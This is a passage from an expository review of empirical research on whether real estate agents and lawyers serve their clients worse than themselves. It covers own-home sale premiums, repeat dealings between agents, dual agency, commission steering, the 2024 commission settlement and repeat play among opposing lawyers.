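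Bernheim and Meer studied 755 sales between 1980 and early 2008, of which brokers handled 133. Brokered homes sold for about 43% more on average, but they were bigger and better. The difference disappeared once Bernheim and Meer adjusted for size, age, neighbourhood and other recorded features. Because homes also differ in unrecorded ways, such as the view, they then compared sales of the same home at different times. By that measure, using a broker lowered the price by 5.9%. When they allowed the prices of expensive and cheap homes to follow different trends, the estimate rose to between 7.5% and 7.7%. These figures come from the 2012 revision of the working paper, which appeared in a journal in 2013.

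In most versions of the analysis, brokers' clients also set lower initial asking prices, by about as much as they later lost on the sale price. This suggests that much of the loss came from brokers' advice on the asking price. The evidence that brokers sold homes faster was weaker and depended on the method.

Some Stanford homeowners seem to have found the study persuasive. An early version circulated on campus in late 2006, and the share of sellers who used a broker fell from 59.5% that year to 28.6% in 2007.

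The estimate is still fragile. Only 189 homes sold more than once in the period, some of them may have deteriorated between sales, and one broker handled 34 of the 133 brokered sales. Clients of one broker also got noticeably higher prices than clients of the others. Results from a larger market are less alarming. Broxterman and Zhou cite a study by Igal Hendel, Aviv Nevo and François Ortalo-Magné of Madison, Wisconsin, where about a fifth of sellers did not use an agent. It found no significant difference in price before commission between homes sold with and without an agent, although those without one took longer to sell. But hiring an agent in Madison, unlike at Stanford, also gave sellers access to the agents' database, which may have offset some of the harm.

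### New kitchens and omitted variables

Levitt and Syverson knew that agents' own homes might be attractive in ways the data did not capture. This is the main challenge to their result, and Liu, Nowak and Smith pursued it in *Asymmetric or Incomplete Information about Asset Values?* (2018) by making fuller use of agents' listing descriptions.

Two houses near Phoenix illustrate the problem. Both had three bedrooms, two bathrooms and just under 1,500 square feet of living space. They were in the same census tract and sold within two weeks of each other in October 2002, one for $124,000 and the other for $88,000. The agent's description of the more expensive house mentioned a custom kitchen, a pool and a spa. The other house needed cosmetic repairs, and its pool needed new plaster.

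A statistical model that used only the location, date and standard features could not account for the difference. The first house sold for about 15% more than the model predicted and the second for about 16% less. When Liu and colleagues added words from the descriptions, the errors shrank to about 1% and 4%. If an agent had owned the first house and a client the second, the simpler model's estimate of the agent's advantage would have included the value of the kitchen and the pool.

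A comparison of agents' and clients' homes has omitted-variable bias if the model leaves out something that affects the price and is more common in one group. Suppose a new kitchen adds 5% to the price, and 60% of agents' homes have one but only 20% of clients' homes do. A model that ignores kitchens will show agents getting 2% more for their own homes (40% of 5%), even if they sell clients' homes just as well.

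Comparing repeat sales of the same house removes the effect of anything permanent, such as the view, but it doesn't remove the effect of changes made between sales. An agent may buy a house with an old kitchen and put in a new one before selling it.

Levitt and Syverson's model included only 61 words and phrases, which they chose themselves. Liu and colleagues started with the 2,000 most common words in each city's listings and used a statistical method called LASSO to discard those that added little to its predictions. They ran it once to find words that predicted the price and again to find words that predicted that an agent owned the home. The second run picked up words that hardly mattered to prices in general but were common in listings for agents' own homes. Many of these involved the word "new", and Liu and colleagues infer that agents often make modest improvements, such as fresh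 paint or new appliances, before they sell. The two runs together kept about 600 words in each city.

| What the model includes | Agents' extra price, Atlanta (2007–2016) | Agents' extra price, Phoenix (2000–2013) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard features only | 3.3% | 4.1% |
| Standard features and Levitt and Syverson's keywords | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| Standard features and the words LASSO selected | 1.5%, not statistically significant | 1.7% |

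A model with hundreds of extra variables can seem to explain a price gap by chance. To test for this, Liu and colleagues randomly reassigned the descriptions among the houses. The gap returned to almost its original size, which shows that the real descriptions contained information about the houses.

Liu and colleagues conclude that agents do not use their knowledge against their clients, but the figures don't support so strong a claim. The Atlanta estimate has a standard error of one percentage point, so the true gap could plausibly be anything from slightly below zero to about 3.5%. The central estimate is close to the one for Phoenix, where the data are more precise and the gap is clearly above zero. However, when Liu and colleagues limited the Phoenix comparison to occupied homes near an agent's own home and to agents who had sold a home of their own, the gap lost statistical significance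 in two of the four periods.

The adjustment may also remove too much. An agent who knows that $500 of paint will add $2,000 to the price may paint his own house but never suggest it to his clients. That would be a failure to serve them, but a model that adjusts for fresh paint attributes the resulting price gap to a difference between the houses. A listing doesn't show whether the client never got the advice or ignored it.

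The new evidence also weakens the patterns that Levitt and Syverson found in Chicago. Agents have a larger knowledge advantage on blocks with varied houses, but, as Broxterman and Zhou point out, those houses can also differ more in ways the data miss. In Atlanta and Phoenix, the price gap before any adjustment for text grew over the years, even as the internet gave sellers more information.

### Banks, companies and sellers in a hurry

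Hayunga and Munneke (2017), in *Examining Both Sides of the Transaction*, found two further problems with earlier studies. The first is that these studies mostly estimated price and selling time separately, which can distort both results because the two affect each other. A seller who holds out for a high price will usually wait longer, and one who needs to move soon will accept less.

The second problem is the comparison group. Hayunga and Munneke had records of 207,527 sales around Dallas and Fort Worth between 2002 and 2013, and companies, government agencies or estates made almost a third of them. About 14% of the sales were foreclosures, which went for roughly 15% less than similar homes. If researchers count all these sellers as "clients", part of the premium that agents seem to get on their own homes will come from the low prices banks get for foreclosed ones.

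In a simple comparison of the Dallas sales, agents' own homes sold for 5.0% more than other homes and stayed on the market about four days longer. Hayunga and Munneke then estimated price and time together, separated the types of seller, and adjusted for foreclosures and several other features of the sale. With these changes, agents got only 2.1% more than private individuals, and time on the market did not differ significantly. Their 2021 article gives the figure as 1.4%, according to Broxterman and Zhou.

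Agents also paid 1.2% less than other individuals when they bought homes for themselves. This suggests another reason they sell at a premium, which is that they are always in the market and can wait for a desperate seller when buying and for a buyer who isn't desperate when selling. A client who has to start a new job in another city next month can't wait, however loyal her agent is. Some of what looks like bad service may therefore result from the client's deadline.

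*Asymmetric Information and Personal Affiliations in Brokered Housing Transactions* (Lopez, 2019) uses details about sellers that most researchers lack, including whether a seller was related to someone with a real estate licence. Licensed sellers got about 1.6%, or $3,200, more than unlicensed ones. The spouses, siblings, parents and other close associates of licence holders got about the same premium.

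An agent's skill in bargaining for himself does not easily explain the result for relatives, which fits the idea that an agent tries harder, or gives franker advice, when he cares what the seller gets. But relatives may also have had help choosing the house when they bought it, and Lopez finds signs that both groups timed their sales to catch rising prices. Better knowledge seems to contribute to the premium, which was larger for sellers with training in valuing property and smaller where public records contained more information about what homes were worth.

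### How much of the gap remains

Broxterman and Zhou put recent estimates of the premium brokers get on their own homes at around 1.5%, compared with about 4% in earlier studies. They think the measured premium will probably disappear as methods improve.

The estimates of the price gap from Phoenix and Dallas and from Lopez all lie between 1.4% and 1.7%, although the studies correct for different problems. Broxterman and Zhou cite two other estimates, 1.5% by Jia Xie and 1.8% by Xun Bian and colleagues. Combining all the corrections might lower the figure further, but adjusting for improvements that clients never heard about may already have made it too low. The best current estimate is about two-fifths of the gap Levitt and Syverson found, which means a client selling their median house would lose about $3,100 instead of $7,700.

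Later studies give less support to the finding that agents' own homes take longer to sell. Most found no significant difference, while Bian and colleagues found that agents sold their own homes 49% faster and Lopez found that they sold them 8% faster. Levitt and Syverson had ruled out better homes and greater effort as explanations for agents' higher prices because agents' homes sold more slowly. If they don't, both explanations are possible again. Clients probably do get slightly less for their homes than agents would, but the evidence no longer favours the view that agents talk them into selling too soon.

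Two other results in Broxterman and Zhou's review suggest that effort and reputation affect how well agents sell clients' homes. Bian and colleagues found that clients' homes sold for 1.4% less, and took 45% longer to sell, when the agent was also selling his own home. Geoffrey Turnbull and colleagues (2020) compared agents before and after they became partners or principal brokers, who have more of a reputation to lose. Agents in these senior positions appeared to do as well selling clients' homes as selling their own.

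### The agent on the other side

The gap between the prices brokers get for their own homes and for clients' homes measures an agency problem between a seller and the seller's broker. It is not evidence that the seller's and buyer's brokers collude, because these studies compare sales by who owns the house, not by who represents the buyer, and none accounts for how often the two brokers have dealt with each other.

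Undetected collusion could still account for part of the gap. Agents would rarely grant favours at their own expense, so favours at clients' expense would widen the gap, though possibly only slightly. If one client sale in ten included a $5,000 favour, the average loss would be $500, or about 0.24% of the price of a $208,000 house. Even the relatively precise Phoenix estimate has a margin of error more than twice that size.

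The discount agents get when they buy homes for themselves looks more suspicious, because the seller's agent in those sales is often dealing with someone in the same trade. Broxterman and Zhou report that Marcus Allen and colleagues (2015) found a discount of 4.0% and took it as a sign that sellers' agents fail their clients when the buyer is another agent. But an agent who watches the market every day can also find bargains without anyone's help, and the discount alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

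Levitt and Syverson found that when the buyer had no separate agent, agents' premium on their own homes rose from 3.3% to 5.2%, but clients' homes sold for the same price as when the buyer had an agent. This is mild evidence against widespread collusion, because if buyers' agents were regularly getting favours at sellers' expense, clients should have got higher prices without them. The evidence is only mild because the seller's agent keeps the whole commission when the buyer has no agent, so he has a strong reason to accept whatever the buyer offers. That could have cost clients as much as they gained from the absence of favours.

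## Brokers who repeatedly deal with each other

Sales records usually name the agent on each side, so researchers can count how many deals any two agents have done together and check whether sellers get less when the two meet again. This comes much closer than the studies of agents' own homes to the comparison with an equally able stranger. But agents who meet often are not typical, which complicates the comparison.

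### Who meets whom

Most agents do too little business to have regular partners. *Competition in the Real Estate Brokerage Industry* (Barwick and Wong, 2019) found that the median agent in eastern Massachusetts handled one transaction a year between 1998 and 2011, and the average agent 2.6. *Higher interest rates transform housing market, Texas real estate workforce* (Dodini, Kenney and colleagues) found that Texas agents with at least one past sale were closing about one sale a quarter in 2022. Even the least demanding version of the favour model required two agents to expect about 1.6 more deals with each other. An agent who does four deals a year with whoever is on the other side can't expect that many more with any one agent.

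The busiest 10% of the Massachusetts agents took part in 81% of completed sales, and 31% of sales had one of them on both sides. Barwick and Wong note that random matching would make these figures 19% and 1%, but their benchmark treats every agent as equally likely to take part in a sale. The actual figures imply that the busiest tenth handled 56% of all sides, counting the buyer's and seller's sides of each sale separately. With that share, chance alone would put them on both sides of about 31% of sales (56% of 56%). As a group, then, the busiest agents meet each other about as often as one would expect from their workload.

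Some pairs of brokers may still seek each other out. In *Importance of Professional Networks in Trade*, Xie (2022) used listing records from a large Midwestern city to estimate that 35% to 55% of trades come about through agents' existing networks. New agents mostly find partners at random and come to rely on their contacts after many deals.

Two agents who have often dealt with each other are likely to be busy and experienced. An experienced seller's agent should raise the price and an experienced buyer's agent should lower it, whether or not the two have ever met.

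### Prices when the agents have met before

Smith, Zahirovic-Herbert and Gibler (2019), in *Building Social Capital at the Expense of Principals*, found that a single-family house sells for less when the two agents have worked together before, and that the effect persisted through the whole market cycle. They explain it with social capital theory. An agent earns a living from many deals with other agents, and pressing for the last few thousand dollars in one sale may damage a relationship that would bring in more over the years. They conclude that agents maximise their income over time by building a network of cooperative colleagues. This behaviour is very close to delegate collusion as defined earlier.

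Fang, Hayunga and Munneke (2026), in *Real estate agents' collaboration and housing outcomes*, reached a different answer for most sales. They used more than 150,000 sales of single-family houses around Dallas and Fort Worth, where Hayunga and Munneke had earlier studied agents' own homes, and again estimated price and selling time together. They also distinguished depth, the number of times a particular pair of agents has dealt with each other, from breadth, how widely an agent collaborates with agents in general.

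In ordinary sales, neither made a material difference to price or selling time once Fang and colleagues had adjusted for the agents' characteristics. The exception was homes that banks had repossessed and were reselling, which sold for roughly 2% to 3% less when the two agents had already done two sales together. Selling time changed little.

Fang and colleagues traced this discount to the negotiation. The longer two agents had dealt with each other, the more willing the seller's agent was to accept a price below the original asking price. On a $200,000 house, a discount of 2% to 3% is $4,000 to $6,000. An agent who personally keeps 1.5% of the price would lose $60 to $90 in commission.

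### Why the studies might disagree

Agents' skill is one possible explanation. Fang and colleagues say that pair history doesn't matter in ordinary sales "once agent characteristics are accounted for", which suggests that it might seem to matter without that adjustment. An experienced buyer's agent gets low prices from agents she has never dealt with as well as from those she has, and she has dealt with more agents than a beginner. Unless a study adjusts fully for her skill, its estimate of the relationship's effect will include part of the effect of her skill.

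The bias can also go in the opposite direction. Agents with many contacts tend to have more repeat partners and also to sell at higher prices, which could hide a discount that familiarity causes. *The More, the Merrier* (Shen and Sun, 2025) counted how many different agents each seller's agent had closed deals with, using over 40,000 sales in Atlanta. An increase of one standard deviation in that number was associated with a 2.61% higher sale price, and the houses did not take longer to sell. On the average $421,000 home, that is about $11,000 (the abstract has $1,100, apparently an error).

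Shen and Sun also found that recent connections raised prices more than older ones. They think connections help because they carry information about buyers and values. An agent who keeps dealing with the same few people may hear less news, so her clients could get lower prices even if the agents aren't doing each other favours.

The mix of sellers can also distort the comparison. In the earlier Dallas data, foreclosed homes sold for about 15% less than similar homes. Suppose banks are the sellers in 30% of sales between familiar agents but only 10% of other sales. A study that ignored who was selling would find that familiar pairs sold homes for 3% less (15% of the 20-point difference), even if familiarity had no effect. And if familiarity lowers prices only in bank sales, a study that pooled all sellers would wrongly suggest that homeowners also got less.

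Timing is a less likely explanation, because Smith and colleagues found lower prices in both good and bad markets. Local custom is harder to rule out, because Dallas is a single market. An exchange of favours may never get started, so the practice could be common in one city and rare in another.

The Dallas result deserves more weight for ordinary sales because it separates the effect of two agents' past dealings with each other from the effect of their individual traits, and it distinguishes sales by homeowners from sales by banks. It doesn't rule out occasional favours, which would barely affect an average price.

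### Why banks might do worse

In the favour model, clients with many houses to sell are the safest, because the agent risks losing their future business. A bank with a stock of repossessed homes has the same power over its agent, but it can use that power only if somebody at the bank notices that a home sold for too little.

A homeowner knows the house, has probably heard what neighbouring houses sold for, and decides on each offer with her own money at stake. The bank employee who approves a sale may be handling dozens of houses in several cities without having seen any of them. He depends on the local agent's account of the roof and the likely buyers, and a shortfall of $5,000 doesn't come out of his salary. The bank relies on the employee, who relies on the agent to negotiate, much as in Tirole's hierarchy. The same people may also meet more predictably in sales of repossessed homes, if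 a few local specialists handle them and the same investors keep buying.

The lower prices may have more innocent explanations. A bank may reasonably take 2% less from a buyer whose agent has a record of closing, because buyers of run-down houses often back out after an inspection. Fang and colleagues found little effect on selling time, so the bank doesn't seem to be accepting less for a faster sale, but a house relisted after a failed deal may have its selling time counted only from the new listing. Prices could also be lower because familiar pairs of agents handle the houses in the worst condition, though a seller's agent who knew about the damage should have set a lower asking price from the start.

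The buyer's agent may instead have learned from earlier deals how far below the asking price this bank will go. The discount would then deepen with each sale, and the seller's agent would gain nothing from it. The delay until after the second joint sale fits this explanation about as well as it fits two agents slowly learning to trust each other.

Following the same pair of agents through sales in which they swap sides would help to tell these explanations apart. If agent A goes easy on agent B when A is selling, and B goes easy on A when B is selling, the natural explanation is that they are trading favours. If A always acts for banks and B always acts for investors, B never sells, so he can't offer A a low price in return. He would have to return the favour some other way, perhaps by bringing A the next buyer.

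Zhenguo Lin, Yingchun Liu and Jia Xie make a stronger claim on weaker evidence in a 2019 abstract for *Agency Problems*, an American Real Estate and Urban Economics Association conference session. They write that when agents collude, the premium on agents' own homes becomes much larger and clients' homes sell at an even deeper discount. The abstract contains no figures and doesn't explain how they identified collusion. Their claim also relies on the own-home premium, which Liu, Nowak and Smith questioned in the same session.

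### One agent on both sides

When the same agent acts for the buyer and the seller, she doesn't have to trust another agent to return a favour. The reward is also much larger. The Star-Telegram's *Zillow data reveals costly real estate conflict of interest* uses the example of a home sold for $403,200, the median American sale price. An agent who finds the buyer herself earns about $24,000 in commission, while one who splits the commission with a buyer's agent earns about $12,000. A buyer with a separate agent would have to offer twice as much for the house before the seller's agent earned more by accepting.

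Clients seem to lose money from this, though less than that incentive might suggest. *In-House Transactions in the Real Estate Brokerage Industry* (Han and Hong, 2014) describes a 2007 study of Hawaii by Gardiner, Heisler, Kallberg and Liu. Homes sold through dual agency went for lower prices and sold faster, but both effects weakened after a 1984 law required agents to disclose fully that they were acting for both sides.

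Han and Hong studied the wider group of sales in which both agents work for the same firm, which make up about 20% of sales in North America. They used records from one large metropolitan area between 2001 and 2009. Some firms there took a cut of each commission, and so earned more when they kept both sides of a deal, while others charged their agents a fixed fee. Buyers' agents at firms that took a cut did more in-house deals, especially when the seller's side offered a low commission. The difference shrank considerably after a new law required agents to tell clients in writing that the firm was acting for both sides.

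By one estimate, buyers' own preferences explain 64.3% of in-house sales, and agents pushing their firm's listings probably explain the rest. In those cases, the buyer ends up with a house that suits her less well than another firm's listing would have.

Sellers' agents can also raise the chance of an in-house deal from the start by making a listing unattractive to other agents. At the American Real Estate and Urban Economics Association session, Bennie Waller and Lingxiao Li reported that listings that offered outside agents a commission of 2% to 2.5% were 54% more likely to end in dual agency than comparable listings that offered over 3%. Listings with few photographs or comments were also more likely to end in dual agency.

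The largest recent estimate is from Zillow's *Selling with one agent on both sides cost home sellers $1.49 billion* (2026), which covers sales from 2023 to 2025. The same individual agent represented both sides in 4.7% of those sales, and Zillow estimates that the sellers in those deals lost about $2,165 each, or roughly half a percent of the median price. Zillow has a stake in the matter because it sells services to agents and runs America's most visited property website, which depends on agents advertising homes publicly. It published the estimate together with a claim that sellers lose money by keeping their homes off the public listing database.

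To estimate the loss, Zillow took its own valuation of each home from three months before the sale, adjusted it for local price changes, and compared it with the sale price. It then compared the median result for dual-agency sales with the median for sales with two agents. This method accounts for size and location, but an automated valuation can easily miss a leaking roof, and a seller in a hurry may be more willing to accept the first buyer her agent brings.

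The $1.49 billion total is less secure than the figure per home. Only 6.8 million of the 15 million sales met Zillow's standards for the comparison, but Zillow seems to have applied the loss to the excluded sales as well, since 4.7% of 15 million sales at $2,165 each comes to about $1.5 billion. *Zillow Claims Off-Market Sellers Lost Over $1.3 Billion* (Garza, 2026) quotes the economist Paul Carrillo, who thought economists would predict the direction of the result but warned that the totals rest on "very strong assumptions". Garza also mentions a study by Hayunga, based on more than 20 years of data, which found that homes sold off the public database fetched a premium, the opposite of Zillow's result.

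A loss of half a percent is a rough guide to what two agents who trade favours might cost a seller. The dual agent has a much stronger motive than they do and needs nobody's cooperation, so it would be surprising if familiar pairs regularly cost ordinary sellers several times as much. On the other hand, many places require dual agents to tell their clients about the conflict, and by 2021 eight American states had effectively banned the arrangement (Consumer Federation of America, 2021). A client with her own agent gets no such warning if he is friends with the other side's agent.

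### Steering buyers away from low commissions

Agents can also harm clients before any negotiation, by choosing which houses to show. Until 2024, American sellers usually paid both agents, and the seller's agent entered the commission offered to the buyer's agent in the listing database, where other agents could see it but buyers could not. A buyer's agent who stood to earn $10,000 on one house and $8,000 on another had a reason to recommend the first. Recommending a house because of its commission is known as steering.

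Barwick, Pathak and Wong (2017), in *Conflicts of Interest and Steering in Residential Brokerage*, studied 653,475 listings in eastern Massachusetts from 1998 to 2011. About 59% offered the buyer's agent a 2.5% commission and 31% offered 2%. Those offering less than 2.5% were 5% less likely to sell and took 12% longer to do so, but the lower commission had little effect on sale price. Barwick and Wong put the delay at about twenty days.

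Low-commission homes might be worse, so Barwick and colleagues compared listings of the same property at different times. Sellers of these homes might also be more patient, so the researchers adjusted for how ambitious the asking price was and, in some tests, compared different sales by the same seller. Agents who charge less might make less effort, so the researchers also matched homes that the same agent had listed in the same year for fees within $500 of each other, but with different offers to the buyer's agent. The seller's agent had equal reason to work on both, and the home with the lower offer was still less likely to sell.

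Barry, Fried and Hatfield (2025), in *Et Tu, Agent?*, found the same pattern across the country and identified a likely mechanism. Buyers' agents watch the database and forward promising houses to their clients, who then look them up online. If agents leave out low-commission houses, those houses should get fewer views online. They did get fewer on Redfin, a property website and brokerage, even when the commission was only slightly below the going rate. Homes with the lowest commissions took 33% longer to sell, and in a typical market their risk of not selling at all was 75% higher. Fried had worked for REX, a discount brokerage that stood to lose from steering. Industry groups deny that steering happens, arguing that agents have a duty to their clients and that buyers would drop an agent who hid good houses from them.

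Most of this could be a one-sided agency problem on a very large scale, because an agent who prefers a $10,000 fee to an $8,000 one doesn't need an understanding with anyone. In the model by Hatfield, Kominers and Lowery, by contrast, agents punish price cutters by avoiding them, even when working with them would earn a fee.

One result from Massachusetts suggests that brokers punish offices for offering low commissions. Low-commission listings did worse when they came from a new office, or from one that had offered low commissions in the past. A buyer's agent who cared only about the fee would treat two houses offering 2% the same, whichever office had listed them. The offices with the largest market shares also bought a smaller fraction of low-commission homes, which could account for about 40% of the worse outcomes. But newer and cheaper offices may serve their clients less well in ways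 that aren't recorded, and a big office may avoid low commissions because it has plenty of other houses to show.

Whatever the motive, the harm doesn't depend on two particular agents knowing each other. A seller who offers 2% will have trouble even with agents her own agent has never met.

### Commissions since the 2024 settlement

In 2019, home sellers in Missouri sued the National Association of Realtors, the main American trade body for estate agents, over these commission rules. A jury awarded them $1.8 billion. In March 2024, the association agreed to a settlement under which it would pay $418 million and change its rules (Cornelissen, McCann and Weiland, 2026, *Escalating Housing Costs, Hidden Listings*). Since August 2024, agents have been barred from advertising the buyer's agent's commission in the listing database, and buyers have had to sign a contract with their own agent before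 touring a home. Sellers may still pay the buyer's agent. A federal appeals court upheld the settlement in August 2026, and Williams (2026), in *Appeals Court Affirms NAR Settlement, Effectively Ending Commission Lawsuit Saga*, expects the new rules to stay.

Commissions fell slightly and have since partly recovered. Inman's *Buyer's Agent Commissions Rebound In Wake Of Settlement* (2025) gives Redfin's average for buyers' agents as 2.51% in early 2023, 2.36% in the quarter when the rules changed, and 2.42% a year later. The net decline since early 2023 is about $360 on the median home. Redfin's *The Average Buyer’s Agent Commission has Risen Slightly* puts the latest average near its level in early 2024, when the association announced the settlement. These averages come from homes that Redfin's agents listed and from buyers it referred to partner agents, so they may not match the whole market.

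Expensive homes are a partial exception. The average commission on homes between $500,000 and $1 million fell from 2.42% in early 2023 to 2.29% two years later (Michigan Public, 2025). The Federal Reserve (2025) expected the changes to take years. In December 2026, *A landmark lawsuit was supposed to help homebuyers save money* (Ostrowski, 2026) explained why the savings had still not arrived.

Cornelissen and colleagues surveyed 223 housing counsellors, who advise mainly first-time buyers, in the summer of 2025. Only 7% said their clients were paying lower commissions than a year before, and 66% said clients negotiated the fee only sometimes or less often. One counsellor in Illinois described clients who saved $1,250 each by negotiating their agents down from 3% to 2.5% on homes costing about $250,000.

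Taking the commission out of the database hasn't hidden it from agents, so they can still steer buyers toward homes that pay them more. Barry and colleagues note that buyers' agents can generally still find out what a seller is offering. Cornelissen and colleagues cite press reports of agents passing on the figure by email and text message, or even by playing a particular film on the television during a showing.

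A counsellor in Oregon told Cornelissen and colleagues that "nobody fights about" the 3% fee, and that a buyer would struggle to find an agent if word got around among agents that the buyer wanted to cut their pay. This is one person's impression, and only 7% of the counsellors surveyed considered finding an agent a difficulty for their clients. But such a punishment would fall on clients as well as on discount agents, and agents who had never worked together could carry it out.

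## Lawyers who face each other often

Repeated dealings between opposing lawyers are harder to study than those between estate agents, where the sale record shows what the seller got. Most lawsuits settle, often on secret terms, and nobody knows what a court would have awarded. Researchers have therefore mostly used court files to measure how long cases took and how they ended.

### Two studies of Philadelphia courts

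Johnston and Waldfogel (2002), in *Does Repeat Play Elicit Cooperation?*, tested Gilson and Mnookin's idea on real lawsuits. They noted that even litigants who are often in court rarely face the same opponent repeatedly, but their lawyers do meet the same opposing lawyers again and again. If the theory is right, cases should end sooner when the lawyers know each other.

Johnston and Waldfogel studied roughly 2,000 civil cases filed in 1994 in the federal court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, which covers Philadelphia. They added the names of the lawyers and their firms to the data and looked for pairs who faced each other repeatedly within those cases. They also adjusted for each lawyer's own speed, because a lawyer who settles everything quickly will do so with any opponent. Even after this adjustment, cases between familiar pairs ended sooner and were more likely to settle.

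With that adjustment, the study nearly compares a familiar opponent with an equally able stranger, but its measure of familiarity is rough. Two lawyers who had opposed each other in a dozen cases before 1994 and only one that year would count as strangers, which would hide some of the effect. But one dispute can produce several lawsuits with the same lawyers, and a single agreement may end them all. That would make familiar pairs look more cooperative than they are.

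A quick settlement, like a quick house sale, may be good or bad for the client. Suppose a man has an injury claim that would bring $90,000 on average at a trial two years away. His lawyer takes a third of whatever he recovers, and expert witnesses at trial would cost him $12,000, so he would keep $48,000. The other side offers $75,000 now. He would keep $50,000 of that, and he accepts.

If $75,000 was the most the other side would pay, the lawyer gave his client good advice. But if another month of argument would have raised the offer to $84,000, the client lost $6,000 after fees. The lawyer may have thought an extra $3,000 in fees wasn't worth a month's work, or he may not have wanted to press a friend. Someone reading the court file couldn't tell which of these three things happened.

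Even a record of settlement amounts might not reveal an exchange of favours. A lawyer for accident victims and a lawyer for insurers could settle one claim for too little and the next for too much, which would leave the average settlement the same and only widen the spread.

Eviction records contain a little more information about what happened to the clients. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *How Eviction Court Governs*, found 26,259 landlord-tenant cases in Philadelphia in which both sides had a named lawyer. In 58.2% of them, the same two lawyers had opposed each other within the previous year. When the lawyers faced each other often, defaults, in which one side loses without contesting the case, were less common and agreements were more common. But in these cases court officers also more often served the writ that authorises the sheriff to remove the tenant.

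| Times the two lawyers had met in the past year | Default | Judgment by agreement | Eviction writ served |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 52.9% | 17.8% |
| Six or more | 9.7% | 72.1% | 26.3% |

This could mean that tenants' lawyers who know the landlord's lawyer sign agreements their clients can't keep, or the lawyers who meet most often may just work for landlords who always enforce their rights. When Papamichalis and Ruane accounted for the judge and both individual lawyers at once, the differences between pairs shrank sharply. A tenant's result seems to have depended much more on who the lawyers and the judge were than on whether the two lawyers knew each other. Papamichalis and Ruane don't claim that familiarity caused any of the differences.

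Papamichalis and Ruane examined 220,622 of the agreements and found that most of the wording came from reusable templates. Once they accounted for the template, the lawyer's identity explained almost nothing about which clauses an agreement contained, which suggests routine rather than favours. Papamichalis and Ruane could link only 121 agreements to a particular pair of lawyers, so whether familiar lawyers write harsher terms remains unknown.

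### Choosing a lawyer in the laboratory

Court records can't show why clients hire cooperative lawyers, or whether they would do so if it were safe. *Does Disputing Through Agents Enhance Cooperation?* (Croson and Mnookin, 1997) tested whether they would if it were safe, with 86 Harvard Law School students who played for real money.

Each student chose a lawyer to play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against another student's lawyer. Over the whole game, two cooperative lawyers earned their clients $5 each, and two "gladiator" lawyers earned their clients $3 each. When a gladiator met a cooperative lawyer, the gladiator's client got $7 and the other client got $1. A student could also pick a third kind of lawyer and specify in advance which rounds that lawyer would cooperate in.

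In one version, 40 students made a single, final choice of lawyer. In the other, 46 students chose under the conditions that Gilson and Mnookin had described. Students in this second version who picked a cooperative lawyer and found that their opponent had not could switch before play began.

| | Chose cooperative lawyer | Chose gladiator | Chose a mixture | Cooperative moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
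| Final choice | 7 | 17 | 16 | 39.0% |
| Chance to switch | 35 | 6 | 5 | 80.4% |

The share of students who chose a cooperative lawyer rose from 17.5% to 76.1%. The 80.4% in the last column overstates how much cooperation followed, because it counts only first choices. Nine students with cooperative lawyers faced another kind, and all nine switched, six to a gladiator and three to a mixture. Counting their new choices instead gives about 64% cooperative moves, based on the published figures. That is still far more than 39%, and 26 of the 46 students ended up in a match between two cooperative lawyers.

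Croson and Mnookin regard this as a test of one small part of the theory. The students knew each lawyer's reputation for certain and could switch for free, which real clients often can't. More importantly for the question of collusion, the lawyers were only sets of instructions, with no fees to earn or colleagues to please, so they could not betray anyone. The experiment is good evidence that clients want cooperative lawyers when they can hire them safely, but it doesn't show whether a human lawyer with the same reputation would stay loyal.

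### Former allies on opposite sides

Lawyers can also know each other from working on the same side. When several companies bring or defend a patent suit together, their lawyers come from different firms and have to coordinate closely. A few years later, some of those lawyers may face each other on behalf of new clients. Professional rules restrict lawyers from acting against former clients, but not from opposing lawyers they once worked with.

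Uribe, Sytch and Kim (2019), in *When Friends Become Foes*, studied 4,913 American intellectual property suits filed between 2000 and 2015, involving 21,757 outside lawyers. For each suit, they calculated the share of opposing lawyer pairs who had once worked on the same side. Suits between lawyers who were former allies generally ended sooner, but the effect reversed when the clients had sued each other before, competed in the same industry or built on each other's patents.

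In suits where a fifth of the lawyer pairs were former allies, the estimated chance of a trial was 14% if the clients had never sued each other and 18% if they all had. Where all the pairs were former allies, the estimates were about 5% and 27%, but these are less reliable because they rest on only 34 suits.

Uribe and colleagues think that lawyers make a show of loyalty when their clients are hostile to the other side. A company that hates its opponent may distrust a lawyer who used to work with the opponent's lawyer, so the lawyer becomes difficult with the other side in order to reassure the client. A senior company lawyer told them in an interview that he might not want outside counsel who was "afraid of hurting their relationship" with the other side.

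To test this, they counted how many entries in each court file recorded an agreement between the lawyers, such as extra time to answer a motion or a new date for a hearing. Lawyers can usually grant such requests without asking the client. Former allies with hostile or competing clients made fewer of these agreements. The researchers estimated that this accounted for between 8% and 24% of the effect on trials, depending on the kind of rivalry, so most of the effect has another explanation.

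Two further details fit the idea of a display. Lawyers made fewer agreements in the 264 suits in which a company's own lawyer took part, and former allies were most difficult when they were still working together on another open case. Clients who can watch their lawyers may suffer less from favours, as the favour model predicted, but a lawyer who is being watched may also fight harder than the case requires.

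The fighting seems to have been expensive. For 1,063 companies, Uribe and colleagues compared the change in share price when a suit ended with the change expected from the wider market's movement. Where the clients had sued each other before and the lawyers had once been allies, the companies lost more than $120 million in market value on average. The estimates took account of who won. The median cost of a large suit was a little over $5 million in 2015, so investors were probably reacting to more than legal fees. For companies that were only competitors, the effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

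This harm depends on the relationship between the two lawyers, since the client would have had no reason for suspicion if they had been strangers. But it isn't delegate collusion, because each lawyer is protecting his standing with his own client, and the lawyers' relationship suffers along with the clients.

### Past opponents

Uribe and colleagues considered whether lawyers were colluding instead. They reasoned that colluding lawyers would run up hours and then settle to avoid the risk of a trial. But lawyers who were former allies and had hostile clients went to trial more often, so the researchers concluded that collusion was not the main tendency.

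That argument is fair for former allies, but it leaves the question open for lawyers who had faced each other before. Uribe and colleagues also measured the share of lawyer pairs in each suit who were past opponents, to adjust their main estimates. Suits between past opponents went to trial less often, lasted somewhat longer and ended with lower share returns for the clients. Returns were 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points lower when every pair had faced each other before than when none had. This is close to the pattern they would have expected from collusion.

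A more ordinary explanation is a long feud between the clients. Companies that keep suing each other tend to bring back the same lawyers, and their feud could easily produce slow cases and disappointed investors. When the lawyers had faced each other before, their clients often had too. The researchers adjusted for this, but they recorded only whether the companies had fought before, not how bitterly. The link with longer cases was also weak enough to be due to chance. The result is a good reason to look more closely at lawyers who have faced each other before, but it is not yet evidence that they collude.

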